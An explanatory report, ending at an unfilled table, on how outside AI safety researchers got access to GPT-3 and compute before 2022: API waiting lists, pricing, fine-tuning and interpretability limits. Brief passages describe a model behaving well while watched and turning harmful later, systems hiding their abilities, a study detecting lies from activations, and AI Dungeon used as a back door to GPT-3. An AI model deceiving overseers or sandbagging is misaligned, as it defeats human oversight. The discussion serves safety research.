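# Model access and compute for outside AI safety researchers before 2022

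## Why did safety researchers want large models, and what did access to one mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. The leading one in 2020 was GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI described in a paper that May. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had copies of the weights. Other people used GPT-3 through an API, a service that takes a user's text, runs the model on its owner's computers and sends text back. Until November 2021, they needed OpenAI's approval to use it.

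Outside safety researchers, who study how to make AI systems safe but do not work for a company that builds the largest models, had to apply for access like everyone else. Some wanted to do things to GPT-3 that no API user could do, and universities could rarely afford to run or train a model of that size themselves. Philanthropists already paid for a good deal of safety research. Whether more of their money could have bought better access between mid-2020 and the end of 2021 depends first on what the researchers wanted large models for.

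### Training, fine-tuning and running

Training starts from random parameters. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token is the unit of text a model works in, on average somewhat shorter than an English word). An algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the true next token a higher probability. If p is the probability the network gave the true token, training lowers the average of −log p over the whole text. This value is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of the true token and becomes large when the network confidently predicts a different one.

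The training text doesn't need labels because it already contains the answers, so developers can use whatever they can scrape from the internet. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, reports that GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 117 million for the original GPT of 2018.

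Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples, and it costs orders of magnitude less than training from scratch. One kind, training from human feedback, matters especially to safety researchers. People judge which of a model's outputs are better, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and an algorithm adjusts the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly.

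Running a model leaves its parameters unchanged. The model predicts a token, software adds that token to the text, and the cycle repeats. This takes far less computation than training, but the computers still have to hold all the parameters at once.

### Five levels of access

A researcher's access to a model can range from a description of it to the complete record of how its developers made it. Each level of access normally includes the lesser ones.

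1. Reading the paper. The reader learns the design, the size and the test results that the developers chose to report, and cannot check anything else. Shevlane remarks that the best description of a model is the model itself.
2. Sending text through an API. The researcher writes a prompt, adjusts a few settings and reads the output. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3's mathematics in this way: they put eight problems with correct answers in front of each new problem, set the randomness to zero and read up to 20 tokens of reply.
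3. Fine-tuning through an API. The researcher uploads examples, the company trains a version of the model on them, and the researcher sends prompts to that version. The company decides which training methods to offer. Training from human feedback needs a loop in which the model produces fresh outputs, receives scores and changes, many times over, and a service that only accepts a file of examples cannot supply that.
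4. Holding the weights. The researcher can fine-tune by any method, remove layers, and record the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input. Interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, mostly starts here.
5. Holding the weights with the training data and checkpoints. Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights from different moments in training. With them a researcher can ask when an ability appeared, and with the data, whether the model had simply seen the answer before.

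Checkpoints let researchers study how a model's behaviour develops during training. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had its own checkpoints of its chess program AlphaZero, and in 2021 its researchers used them to trace what the program learned and when. According to Shevlane, AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces before it knew any openings, then acquired basic opening knowledge in a short burst and refined it slowly over hundreds of thousands of training steps. Researchers doing such work hope that knowing how a behaviour arises will let them steer training away from dangerous ones.

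Academics in this field expected one another to publish the code and the trained model along with the paper, so GPT-3 gave them less access than they were used to. BigScience, a collaboration that set out to build an open model, complained that outsiders could not answer many important questions about GPT-3 because they lacked its training data and checkpoints. BigScience had an interest in saying so, and Shevlane thinks the API served researchers better than the complaint suggests, but outsiders did lack the data and checkpoints.

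### The researchers outside the companies

The best-known university group was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Early in 2021, some of its members were preparing a Minecraft benchmark for systems that learn from human feedback. Among the non-profits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked mainly with mathematics and philosophy and needed little computing power, while Ought was building a research assistant on top of GPT-3. Independent researchers, some with grants and some with day jobs, published on web forums.

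Connor Leahy, a founder of the volunteer collective EleutherAI, wanted a downloadable model like GPT-3 so that academics with few resources could study its insides. In an interview with Shevlane, he agreed that he saw the model as something like an unexplored ocean. He also believed that monitoring what later systems computed would help people prevent catastrophic failures in them. Several of Shevlane's other interviewees said that building models took the resources of a large company, but that academics could still work on understanding them. Outsiders therefore had a reason to want access to large models even if they didn't want to train any.

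### Cotra's case for working on large models

Ajeya Cotra (2021) made the fullest argument in a March post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, but she gave her own views and said the organisation was not seeking applications for such work.

Cotra's main example is health advice. GPT-3's training text included a vast amount about illnesses and remedies, and certain prompts suggested that the model could use this, perhaps well enough to beat advice from strangers on Reddit. Asked a medical question, however, GPT-3 tended to continue the text as some random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to close this gap between what the model could do and what its users could get out of it, in cases where the people supervising the model know less about the subject than it does. She saw this as a small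 version of the long-term problem that worried her, how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves at nearly everything.

The task has to be what she calls fuzzy, meaning that no simple program can score the answers. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human, and it could be trained using only the game's rules, which determine who won, but no comparable signal exists for good medical advice.

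Cotra set this work against three older kinds of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want:

- Conceptual research, with pen and paper, which usually aims at one solution that would hold for systems of any capability. Her examples are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work on human feedback at OpenAI.
- Gridworlds and games, in which researchers reproduce a safety problem in a small artificial setting, such as an agent moving about a board of squares. DeepMind (2017) had called such simple environments a necessary step towards safer general systems.
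- Mainstream machine-learning safety, chiefly interpretability and robustness. This did use fairly large networks, though seldom with any special attention to models that know more than their supervisors.

None of the three depended on a model like GPT-3. Cotra's explanation is that until about 2019 researchers had hardly any accessible models that could exceed human performance on fuzzy tasks, and the field had largely settled its research agendas by then. If she is right, the demand for access was new in 2020, which helps to explain why no institution was ready to meet it.

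She asked for a high level of access. She thought a project should usually fine-tune an existing model with well over a billion parameters, preferably many more, and would probably need to train it from human feedback. Her nearest precedent was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a model on people's judgements of summaries of Reddit posts until its summaries beat the posters' own. Optimising too hard against the learned scores made the summaries repetitive and offensive, so they added a penalty for straying too far from human examples. An outsider who could only send prompts to a finished model could not have repeated any of this work.

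As a next step, Cotra proposed "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task that the model does better than one group of people but worse than a more expert group. They then look for a way for the less capable group to train the model as well as the experts could. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, with help from other models or by splitting the work into small pieces. Professional engineers would be the standard for comparison.

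Cotra thought that researchers could make meaningful progress with existing models, and she did not limit this to GPT-3. She urged any university laboratory able to fine-tune T5, a family of models that Google had released openly, to consider starting. She expected that most of her readers would not be in a position to do so. She said the bottleneck was a shortage of organisations offering jobs doing this work, and she directed job-seekers to OpenAI and DeepMind, where outside researchers could get access to models by becoming employees.

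### Were toy models or theory a better use of effort?

A researcher who commented under the post thought Cotra had undersold small experiments. One can build a toy model of a phenomenon, such as a small system that holds information its users cannot easily reach, and then look for ways to extract the information. The commenter judged this about as valuable as her proposal and much cheaper, and gave Krueger (2020), *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, as their own example. That paper concerns algorithms whose outputs change the data they later receive, as when a recommender system alters which users stay. Such an algorithm can improve its score by changing its users instead of predicting them better, and Krueger warns that a change in the training method can bring out a hidden incentive of this kind. He illustrates the effect in a simulated recommendation environment,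 which does not require a model of GPT-3's size.

Cotra replied that practice should resemble the real task as closely as possible. She thought toy experiments would teach researchers less about the practical side of collecting human judgements and do less to make current systems useful, and that they could miss solutions that depend on how large models behave. She acknowledged that large models take more money and time, and described her reason for preferring them as broad, but one she would still bet on. The commenter answered that the two approaches complement each other, because so many things vary at once in a large experiment that a good result may not confirm the idea behind it.

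Both had a point. Their disagreement depends on whether a gap that researchers build into a small system by hand resembles the one that training leaves in a large system, and nobody could settle that in 2021 without experiments on both. If toy models were nearly as good for this research, lacking GPT-3's weights held safety work back only a little. Similarly, one of Shevlane's interviewees said that interpretability researchers still understood so little about small models that they did not yet need the largest ones.

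The argument for doing theory instead was that researchers should work directly on a candidate solution, such as Christiano's proposals for getting a model to reveal everything it knows. Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commenting on a draft, worried that if projects had to produce something useful, most of the effort would go into engineering irrelevant to safety. Cotra answered that few people understood Christiano's ideas well enough to design tests of them, and that the ideas might change considerably within a year or two. By her account, Christiano thought theory was a better use of his own time but considered her kind of work among the best that many people could do. She conceded that her projects did not directly address the problem of a model that behaves well in training because it is being watched and turns harmful later.

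Companies might have done the work anyway, since they also want useful models. Cotra guessed that without Christiano, whose motive was long-term risk, a paper like the one on summaries would have come a year or more later. Because Christiano worked inside OpenAI, this guess is better evidence that motive mattered than that outsiders were needed. A reviewer who revisited the post about 20 months later found that many people had by then fine-tuned language models with human feedback, but few had tried sandwiching. Scarce access can hardly be the only reason so few had tried it.

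### From GPT-2 to the end of 2021

GPT-2 was the first language model that OpenAI held back. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, so it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It then released larger versions one at a time so that others could study each. The plan depended on other laboratories not releasing equivalents, and Shevlane points out that many could afford to train one. Many researchers also objected that they were best placed to study the risks. With GPT-3, OpenAI dropped staged release and kept the weights for good.

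- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full model.
- May 2019: OpenAI adopts the name "staged release" for its policy.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- May and June 2020: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, then opens the API to approved applicants.
- March 2021: Cotra publishes her post, and EleutherAI releases GPT-Neo, a much smaller model that anyone can download.
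- June 2021: EleutherAI's GPT-J follows, with 6 billion parameters.
- November 2021: OpenAI stops requiring approval for research and personal use of GPT-3 in the countries it serves.

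## Who was allowed to use GPT-3 before the waiting list ended?

OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta, a trial version for people it had approved. A few companies, including Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet, had tried the service before the launch, as had researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California. VentureBeat reported that use would be free for the first two months and that only "qualified customers" would get in. Everyone else could apply and wait. OpenAI required approval until 18 November 2021.

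### Why OpenAI chose an API

In its launch post, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the weights:

- Income from the API would help to pay for OpenAI's research, including its work on safety and policy.
- The largest models took so much skill and money to run that hardly anyone except a big company could have used the weights. Smaller businesses could use an API.
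- OpenAI could respond to misuse. It could cut off a harmful user, or start with few users and add more, whereas nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

The cost argument explains why an API was useful to small users, but not why OpenAI should withhold the weights from a university that could have run the model. The other two arguments do apply to safety researchers, because anyone with the weights could sell a rival service or pass on a copy. OpenAI would have had to trust each recipient not to. It had taken that risk with GPT-2, which it sent to some academics before the full release. Shevlane notes that the API required less trust.

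Shevlane also gives a reason for OpenAI to want researchers on the API. If OpenAI had shut them out, they would have pushed harder for an equivalent model they could download, and once such a model was available, anyone could have used it to get around OpenAI's rules.

People needed OpenAI's approval to start experimenting with GPT-3, and developers needed it again before they released an application to the public. In the second review, OpenAI asked who would use the application, how open-ended it was and what the developer would do about misuse. Researchers who only ran experiments could skip this review, so the obstacle for safety work was the waiting list.

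### The waiting list

Applicants filled out a form about their background and why they wanted access, according to Educative's programming tutorial *Accessing the OpenAI API*. OpenAI then admitted people in batches and monitored what they did. At launch, the users were a few companies and a few researchers, such as Janelle Shane. Dynamically Typed's newsletter article *GPT-3 demos* reported that summer that OpenAI had begun inviting people on the list over the previous few weeks.

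In September 2020 OpenAI told Tech Monitor (2020) that the API was still in a limited private beta and that it had no schedule for general release. By the following March, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and OpenAI's models were generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

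OpenAI was therefore admitting people in large numbers well before it ended the waiting list. The list must have delayed many applicants rather than permanently excluding them, and someone who applied in the summer of 2020 was much less likely to be admitted than someone who applied in the spring of 2021. The typical wait and the number of applicants OpenAI turned down are unknown.

### The academic access programme

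Researchers could also apply to a separate programme for free use of the API. OpenAI said it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers" and already had results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. It reported tens of thousands of applicants for the programme and said it was prioritising research on fairness and representation.

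That applicant figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI last updated the launch post on 18 September 2020, so the figure may date from then rather than June. Four days later, OpenAI gave the same figure, tens of thousands, for applications to the API as a whole, so it may have been counting everyone who wanted GPT-3, academic or not. Either way, the programme had far more applicants than places.

The online form listed five areas in which OpenAI was initially looking for collaborations:

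- fairness and representation
- robustness
- model exploration, which meant finding out what the models could do
- interdisciplinary research
- the potential for misuse

Alignment was not on OpenAI's list of research areas, though OpenAI welcomed suggestions for others, and a researcher could have presented much alignment work as robustness or model exploration. OpenAI did include alignment in its later Researcher Access Program. Its *Sharing & publication policy* lists alignment first among the directions OpenAI considers especially important, and includes the question of how to tell what objective, if any, a model is pursuing. In 2020, then, safety researchers could apply, but priority went to people studying other problems.

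The best evidence on who got in comes from Shevlane's interviews. Someone at OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, said that more than 15 universities were on the platform. At some of them, a senior academic was responsible for ten investigators with ten different projects, and OpenAI left much of the choice of research to these people. Shevlane dates the conversation to November 2021 but also places it four months after the beta opened, which would be autumn 2020. The 2020 date is more likely. If each of 15 universities had ten investigators, the programme would have reached about 150 people across all fields, which is more than OpenAI's equivalent scheme for GPT-2 served but very few compared with the number of applicants.

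Free access also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* warned that free trials and academic access might not last. GPT-3 was too big to run on a single computer with a few graphics processors, so researchers who lost access could not simply continue their work elsewhere.

### Quotas

Researchers with access could not always use GPT-3 as much as they wanted. A language researcher whom Shevlane calls Frankie described working with a student under a monthly quota. The student had to decide which experiments were worth running on the biggest model, and towards the end of the month they hurried to use what was left of the quota before it reset. Another interviewee had never used the API but expected to hit its limits quickly, because they were used to running very large numbers of experiments as though each were free.

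Cameron described the same problem from OpenAI's side. One group in the academic programme ran so many experiments that it became the "third biggest customer for a couple of weeks", though it paid nothing. OpenAI had to tell the group how much its work was costing.

Frankie proposed letting academics pay for extra use from their own funds. Shevlane points out that cost was only part of the reason for the quotas, which also made it harder to misuse GPT-3 on a large scale or to copy it by training a new model on its outputs. A grant would have covered the cost, but to address the other risks OpenAI needed either to trust particular researchers or to monitor them better. Shevlane is unsure whether the quotas differed between members of the academic programme and other users.

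### What GPT-3 cost to use

The free period lasted longer than the two months OpenAI had announced. Charges began on 1 October 2020, under a price list that the independent writer Gwern Branwen had posted on Reddit about a month earlier. OpenAI confirmed to Tech Monitor that there would be four plans. The Next Web gives the details:

- Explore was free for three months or 100,000 tokens, whichever ran out first.
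- Create cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens, plus 8 cents for each further 1,000.
- Build cost $400 a month for 10 million tokens, plus 6 cents for each further 1,000.
- Scale had no list price, and large users had to negotiate.

Synced's *Is OpenAI's GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) explains that OpenAI charged for tokens in the prompt as well as in the reply. A researcher who put solved examples before every new problem, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, would therefore pay for all the examples each time.

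OpenAI later charged by the token without a monthly plan. The largest model, Davinci, cost 6 cents per 1,000 tokens until September 2022, when OpenAI cut the price to 2 cents. The Decoder reports that the cut came after almost two years, so the 2021 price was probably 6 cents. OpenAI also offered three smaller models, Curie, Babbage and Ada, at much lower prices.

Suppose a researcher sends 10,000 questions to GPT-3, and each question and its answer together take 1,000 tokens. At 6 cents per 1,000 tokens, the total of 10 million tokens costs $600. The table shows the cost of the same experiment at the other prices if the researcher runs it within one month.

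| Plan or model | Price | Cost of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Create, from October 2020 | $100 for 2 million tokens, then 8 cents per 1,000 | $740 |
| Build, from October 2020 | $400 for 10 million tokens | $400 |
| Davinci, until September 2022 | 6 cents per 1,000 | $600 |
| Curie, until September 2022 | 0.6 cents per 1,000 | $60 |
| Babbage, until September 2022 | 0.12 cents per 1,000 | $12 |
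| Ada, until September 2022 | 0.08 cents per 1,000 | $8 |

A funded research group could afford this. The free plan covered only 100 such questions, and running the full experiment with ten wordings of each prompt would have cost $6,000 on Davinci. That would have been a noticeable expense for a student without a grant, but it is small compared with a researcher's salary.

Synced questioned in its headline whether the prices were too high for researchers, but most of the complaints it collected were about businesses. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worried that start-ups would need income or capital early and that the prices favoured established companies. Murat Ayfer, who ran a free website that wrote philosophical arguments on request, told Tech Monitor that its use up to then would have cost close to $18,000. Unlike someone who runs a free public service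 and pays for whatever visitors type, a researcher can control the cost by deciding how many questions to ask.

A safety group with a modest grant could have paid for a large number of answers from GPT-3, but it first needed OpenAI to approve its account, and there was no listed price for approval.

### Microsoft's licence

On 22 September 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products and services. OpenAI said the deal would not affect API access for current or future users. Researchers on the waiting list still had to wait, and those with access still had quotas.

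The licence did allow a second company to offer the model. In 2021 Microsoft announced a service offering GPT-3 on Azure, its cloud computing platform (*New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*). The service added little to the access outsiders already had. It was open to selected customers, who could use GPT-3 but not modify it, according to *GPT-3 for All*, a news item from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

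The same item describes Microsoft's rights as exclusive commercial access. If that is accurate, Microsoft's contract, as well as OpenAI's concerns about misuse, would probably have been an obstacle for a philanthropist who wanted another cloud company to run GPT-3 for researchers. It is less clear whether the contract would have stopped OpenAI from lending the weights to a university for non-commercial work.

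### Contacts and refusals

Many researchers seem to have got access to GPT-3 without using the academic programme. Shevlane saw one researcher complain on Twitter about lacking access when everyone else there appeared to have it. The next day, the researcher thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for providing it. Shevlane got access himself after writing to someone at OpenAI to ask for an interview about GPT-3.

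These are only two cases, but they suggest that it helped to know someone at OpenAI, or at least to be visible to its staff. Many safety researchers probably had this advantage, since their field was small and OpenAI employed some of its members. A newcomer in a country with no safety community could only apply through the form.

The clearest first-hand account of a refusal comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, who were critics of language models rather than alignment researchers. They wanted to test GPT-3's common sense in August 2020. They wrote in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that OpenAI refused them access. Their *MIT Technology Review* article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, says that OpenAI put them off indefinitely despite repeated requests, while giving the media wide access.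 This sounds more like an unanswered request than a formal rejection. Marcus had already published a critique of GPT-2, but neither account shows that this was why they didn't get access.

Douglas Summers-Stay, a colleague who had access, ran 157 tests for Marcus and Davis. In one, a person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these totals were essentially meaningless because they had chosen the questions to be hard. The tests showed that GPT-3 made certain mistakes, but they were a poor basis for measuring how often. Marcus and Davis also complained that relying on a colleague's access had limited them to a small number of examples and left them less time to investigate, so they might have missed more serious problems.

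No similar account by an alignment researcher is known, and there is good evidence that some were admitted. Ought had access for its research assistant, and safety researchers published tests of the model in 2021. Connor Leahy told Shevlane that two junior researchers from outside OpenAI were probably the best users of GPT-3 in the world, so seniority cannot have been a requirement. But nobody has published how many safety researchers OpenAI admitted or kept waiting. Shevlane, who studied the matter more closely than most, had no statistics even for researchers in general.

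Some researchers may not have tried hard to get access. In undated notes on the limits of the API, Krueger said he had not used it and had spent only a few hours on the Playground, its web page for trying out prompts. He thought people with full access to a model play with it on a whim, stumble on unexpected things, and try out research ideas more readily. He also listed obstacles unrelated to OpenAI's permission. A group might have no experience with large language models, or nobody nearby who worked on them and talked about them.

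### AI Dungeon as a way in

People without an account had one other way to reach GPT-3, the text adventure game AI Dungeon, in which the player types an action and a language model continues the story. From the summer of 2020, paying players could choose a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3. They could also write their own opening, which let them have a character answer any question they wanted to ask the model.

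Alignment researchers used GPT-3 through the game AI Dungeon. In *To what extent is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, Alex Turner (2020) interviewed a character in the game about physics, asking, for example, where a bullet would go if fired straight up in a world without gravity. His post, on a forum for alignment research, also told readers how to use GPT-3 without API access. Marcus and Davis tried their questions on AI Dungeon first and dropped those it answered sensibly, which is another reason their totals are such weak evidence.

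On 2 August the game's maker, Nick Walton, told such users on Twitter that AI Dungeon was a poor test of GPT-3 (nickwalton00, 2020). When a player wrote a custom opening, GPT-2 produced the first reply. Walton's company had set this up to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. Later replies came from a version of GPT-3 that was fine-tuned on text adventures, was given only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story, and could not produce certain words. One person replied that they were seeing more GPT-3 demonstrations from AI Dungeon than from the official API. On 19 August Turner updated his post with a note about the game's first reply.

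The hidden switch between models misled at least one careful experimenter, a forum user who gave a character in the game a moral problem involving two buttons. When the user built up the conversation one exchange at a time, seven of ten replies chose the button that saved people and the other three gave no answer. When the user pasted in the same conversation as a single prompt, only five of ten replies made any sense. GPT-3 seemed strangely sensitive to how the conversation had been entered. Given Walton's announcement, a more mundane explanation is that the replies to the pasted prompt came from GPT-2.

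Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, commented on another experiment in the game. A programmer had asked a character called John whether sets of brackets were balanced, and John got some of them wrong. As Shevlane recounts, Yudkowsky suggested that GPT-3 might be able to do better and was giving wrong answers because John would. He feared that more powerful systems would one day misrepresent their abilities to their users. The idea was worth testing, but a model fine-tuned to write adventure stories was poorly suited to testing it, because the fine-tuning had taught it to stay in character.

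AI Dungeon gave outsiders a cheap way to form hunches about GPT-3. Researchers needed the API to check those hunches, because they had to know which model was producing the output and what text it had received.

### What changed in November 2021

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list. It said that progress with safeguards had made this possible, citing models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and its ability to monitor users for misuse. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that developers could now sign up and start at once, but still needed approval for production-scale applications. Researchers could therefore experiment with GPT-3 without first asking for access.

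Developers in Cuba, Iran and Russia still could not use the API after the waiting list ended, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). Shevlane counted 152 supported countries in March 2022, and China was not among them.

OpenAI also tightened its content rules as it opened the service. Users were not allowed to knowingly generate hate speech, deceptive text, malware or several other kinds of material. Safety researchers sometimes need a model to produce such text to learn when it will do so. OpenAI said that it worked with researchers who wanted to study these harms, so researchers probably still had to talk to the company before running this kind of experiment.

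## What could researchers not do through the API?

The GPT-3 API, which OpenAI described as "text in, text out", could also return the model's probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI now allows at most five of these, plus the token actually produced, though the limit may have been different in 2020. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so researchers could see the probabilities of only a tiny fraction of them.

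With even a few probabilities, a researcher could, for example, compare how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to a question instead of sampling many replies and counting them. But these probabilities were only the final result of the model's computation. In March 2021, an interviewee whom Shevlane calls Robin said API users could not change the weights, fine-tune the model however they liked, remove layers or inspect the activations.

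### Reading the activations

The API did not return a model's activations. Models like GPT-3 work in layers, and the activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes on. The largest GPT-2, for example, has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per token.

Connor Leahy told Shevlane about an experiment that needs them. He and his EleutherAI colleagues trained classifiers to recognise qualities such as rudeness or funniness from the activations of one of their own models. An experiment of this kind goes as follows:

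1. Collect some texts and have people label each one as rude or polite.
2. Run each text through the language model and save the activations from every layer.
3. Train a separate classifier for each layer. A simple one multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and calls the text rude if the total is above some threshold. The language model itself does not change.
4. Try each classifier on new texts and compare the layers.

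Leahy said the classifiers did better with each deeper layer until the last, where performance collapsed. He concluded that the second-to-last layer held the most information about meaning. A plausible reason is that the last layer has to produce the next token, and the rudeness of the text so far matters only if it affects that token. Leahy's report was informal and unpublished, and he gave no figures.

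A researcher with only the API could have pasted each text into a prompt and asked GPT-3 whether it was rude. But if GPT-3 answered wrongly, the researcher would not know whether information about the rudeness was missing inside the model or was present but not reflected in the answer. Cotra wanted researchers to close this same gap between what a model can do and what its users get out of it. The researcher also could not tell from the answer at which layer the information appeared. Training a classifier on the API's probabilities would not have solved this, because the model produces those probabilities after the point where Leahy saw the information disappear.

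In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much activations help in a similar task, detecting lies. They had four downloadable language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, judge statements true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. They then used a small neural network to pick out the lies. Its score was the chance that it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

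With 3,000 example conversations but no activations, the average score was 0.90. With only 100 examples and the activations of one layer near the output, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and that layer, it was 0.98. Adding more layers helped very little. In Llama, one of the four models, the last layer used was 97% of the way through the network, which is consistent with Leahy's observation that the information is still there shortly before the end.

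Activations helped detectors recognise the kinds of lie they had been trained on, but did not provide a general lie detector. With all the activations and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when detectors were tested on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. For one of these new kinds, detectors that used only the text and its probabilities did slightly better than those that also used activations.

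### The logit lens

In August 2020, two months after the API opened, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gave an early example of what outsiders could do with open weights. The post *interpreting GPT* introduced a method called the logit lens and applied it to the largest GPT-2.

After the last layer, GPT-2 turns its activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It computes these probabilities as softmax(Wh), where h is the list of 1,600 activations, W is the table that converts between such lists and tokens, and softmax is a function that turns any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Nostalgebraist applied the same formula to the activations of earlier layers to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

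Early layers often gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and later layers refined the prediction. The test passage came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. GPT-2's top prediction after "an aut" was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "175", its top prediction was at first "million" and then a comma, instead of the correct "billion".

In another test, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice, and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". It reached this prediction only in its last few layers, even though the repetition was obvious from the text. Someone who saw only the output would have known that the prediction was right, but not how late the model reached it.

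Because the weights were public, nostalgebraist could share a notebook that let readers repeat the experiment. Two readers suggested a further measurement, which corrected the post's first impression that the model discards its input almost at once. It showed that some rare words, including "plasma", left a clear trace in later layers.

Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information in the activations. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that the lens failed to give plausible predictions for EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and BigScience's open model BLOOM. Findings about GPT-2's internals therefore might not apply to GPT-3, and API users had no way to check.

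### Changing the internals

A classifier can show that a model's activations contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. To find out, a researcher has to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Shevlane gives the example of a researcher who suspects that certain neurons (the individual units in a layer) perform a particular function and tests this by altering the relevant weights. API users could not do this because they could change only the prompt and a few settings.

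Later work suggests that this kind of test can reveal things that prompts miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test for bias that alters a model's activations. The test often indicated substantial bias in models that had seemed to show little in tests of their inputs and outputs. The researchers then confirmed the bias by changing the prompts in a different way, so someone with only an API might have found it too, but would have had to know which prompts to try.

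### The training data and the checkpoints

Much of the excitement about GPT-3 came from its apparent ability to do tasks it had not been trained to do. An interviewee whom Shevlane calls Jan doubted that anyone could be sure of this without the training data, since the answers might have been on the internet. The obvious experiment is to search the training text for a problem that GPT-3 solved. API users could not do this, so they could only write new problems and hope that nothing similar was in the data.

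Shevlane did not know whether OpenAI withheld the data to delay imitators or for legal reasons (much of it was probably under copyright). He suggested letting researchers search the data without downloading it, which would have been enough for Jan's purpose.

OpenAI also offered only the finished models, so outsiders could not trace how GPT-3's abilities had developed during training, as DeepMind had done for its chess program. Anthropic later studied a sudden jump in a language model's abilities by comparing checkpoints, or versions saved during training, from just before and just after the jump. The smaller GPT-3 models on the API were no substitute, because they were separate networks and not earlier stages of the large one. Shevlane thought OpenAI could have offered tens or hundreds of checkpoints through the API, so this was a limit of OpenAI's service and not of APIs in general.

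### Fine-tuning without human feedback

When OpenAI launched the API in June 2020, it said that users could improve performance by training the API on examples or through human feedback. Most users had to wait about a year to train it on examples. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning Beta Release* opened fine-tuning to everyone with API access. The notice is undated, but a user's reply links to an article from July 2021. Users could fine-tune Ada, Babbage and Curie themselves but had to request Davinci, the largest model, through a form.

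Fine-tuning left its trial stage on 14 December 2021, when OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) invited all API customers to fine-tune GPT-3 by uploading a file and running one command. Fewer than 100 examples could make a difference. According to OpenAI, Elicit, Ought's research assistant, gave results that were 17% more accurate with a fine-tuned model than with prompts alone. Robin also saw fine-tuning as a research tool, because changing a model's weights gives a different view of what it knows and can do.

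Cotra had wanted researchers to train models from human feedback, but the new service did not allow that. API users could supply only examples for the model to imitate. They could not supply scores or add a penalty to the training formula, as OpenAI had done with its summarising model. Krueger also noted that users could not control fine-tuning settings or use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by scoring what it does, though he thought it was probably good to be careful about offering it.

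OpenAI also told a user that nobody could fine-tune a model that was already fine-tuned. Every run started from one of the original models, so a researcher could not train a model, collect new judgements and then train the same model further.

Researchers could have partly worked around this by asking people to choose the best of several outputs, adding the chosen outputs to the file of examples and training a fresh model on the larger file. They could also have trained their own scoring model and used it to pick GPT-3's best answers. But a model trained on the chosen outputs would learn only to imitate good outputs. It would not learn what to avoid from the rejected ones, as it would from low scores in reinforcement learning.

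### Which model was it?

OpenAI did not say how many parameters the API models had, so researchers studying whether a problem gets better or worse as models grow had to guess the sizes of the models they were comparing.

In 2021, EleutherAI estimated the sizes of the four API models by running them on standard tests and comparing their scores with those OpenAI had reported in the GPT-3 paper for versions of known size. The table gives two of the tests. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it has to choose the most plausible continuation.

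| API model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | Closest version in the GPT-3 paper | Its LAMBADA | Its HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
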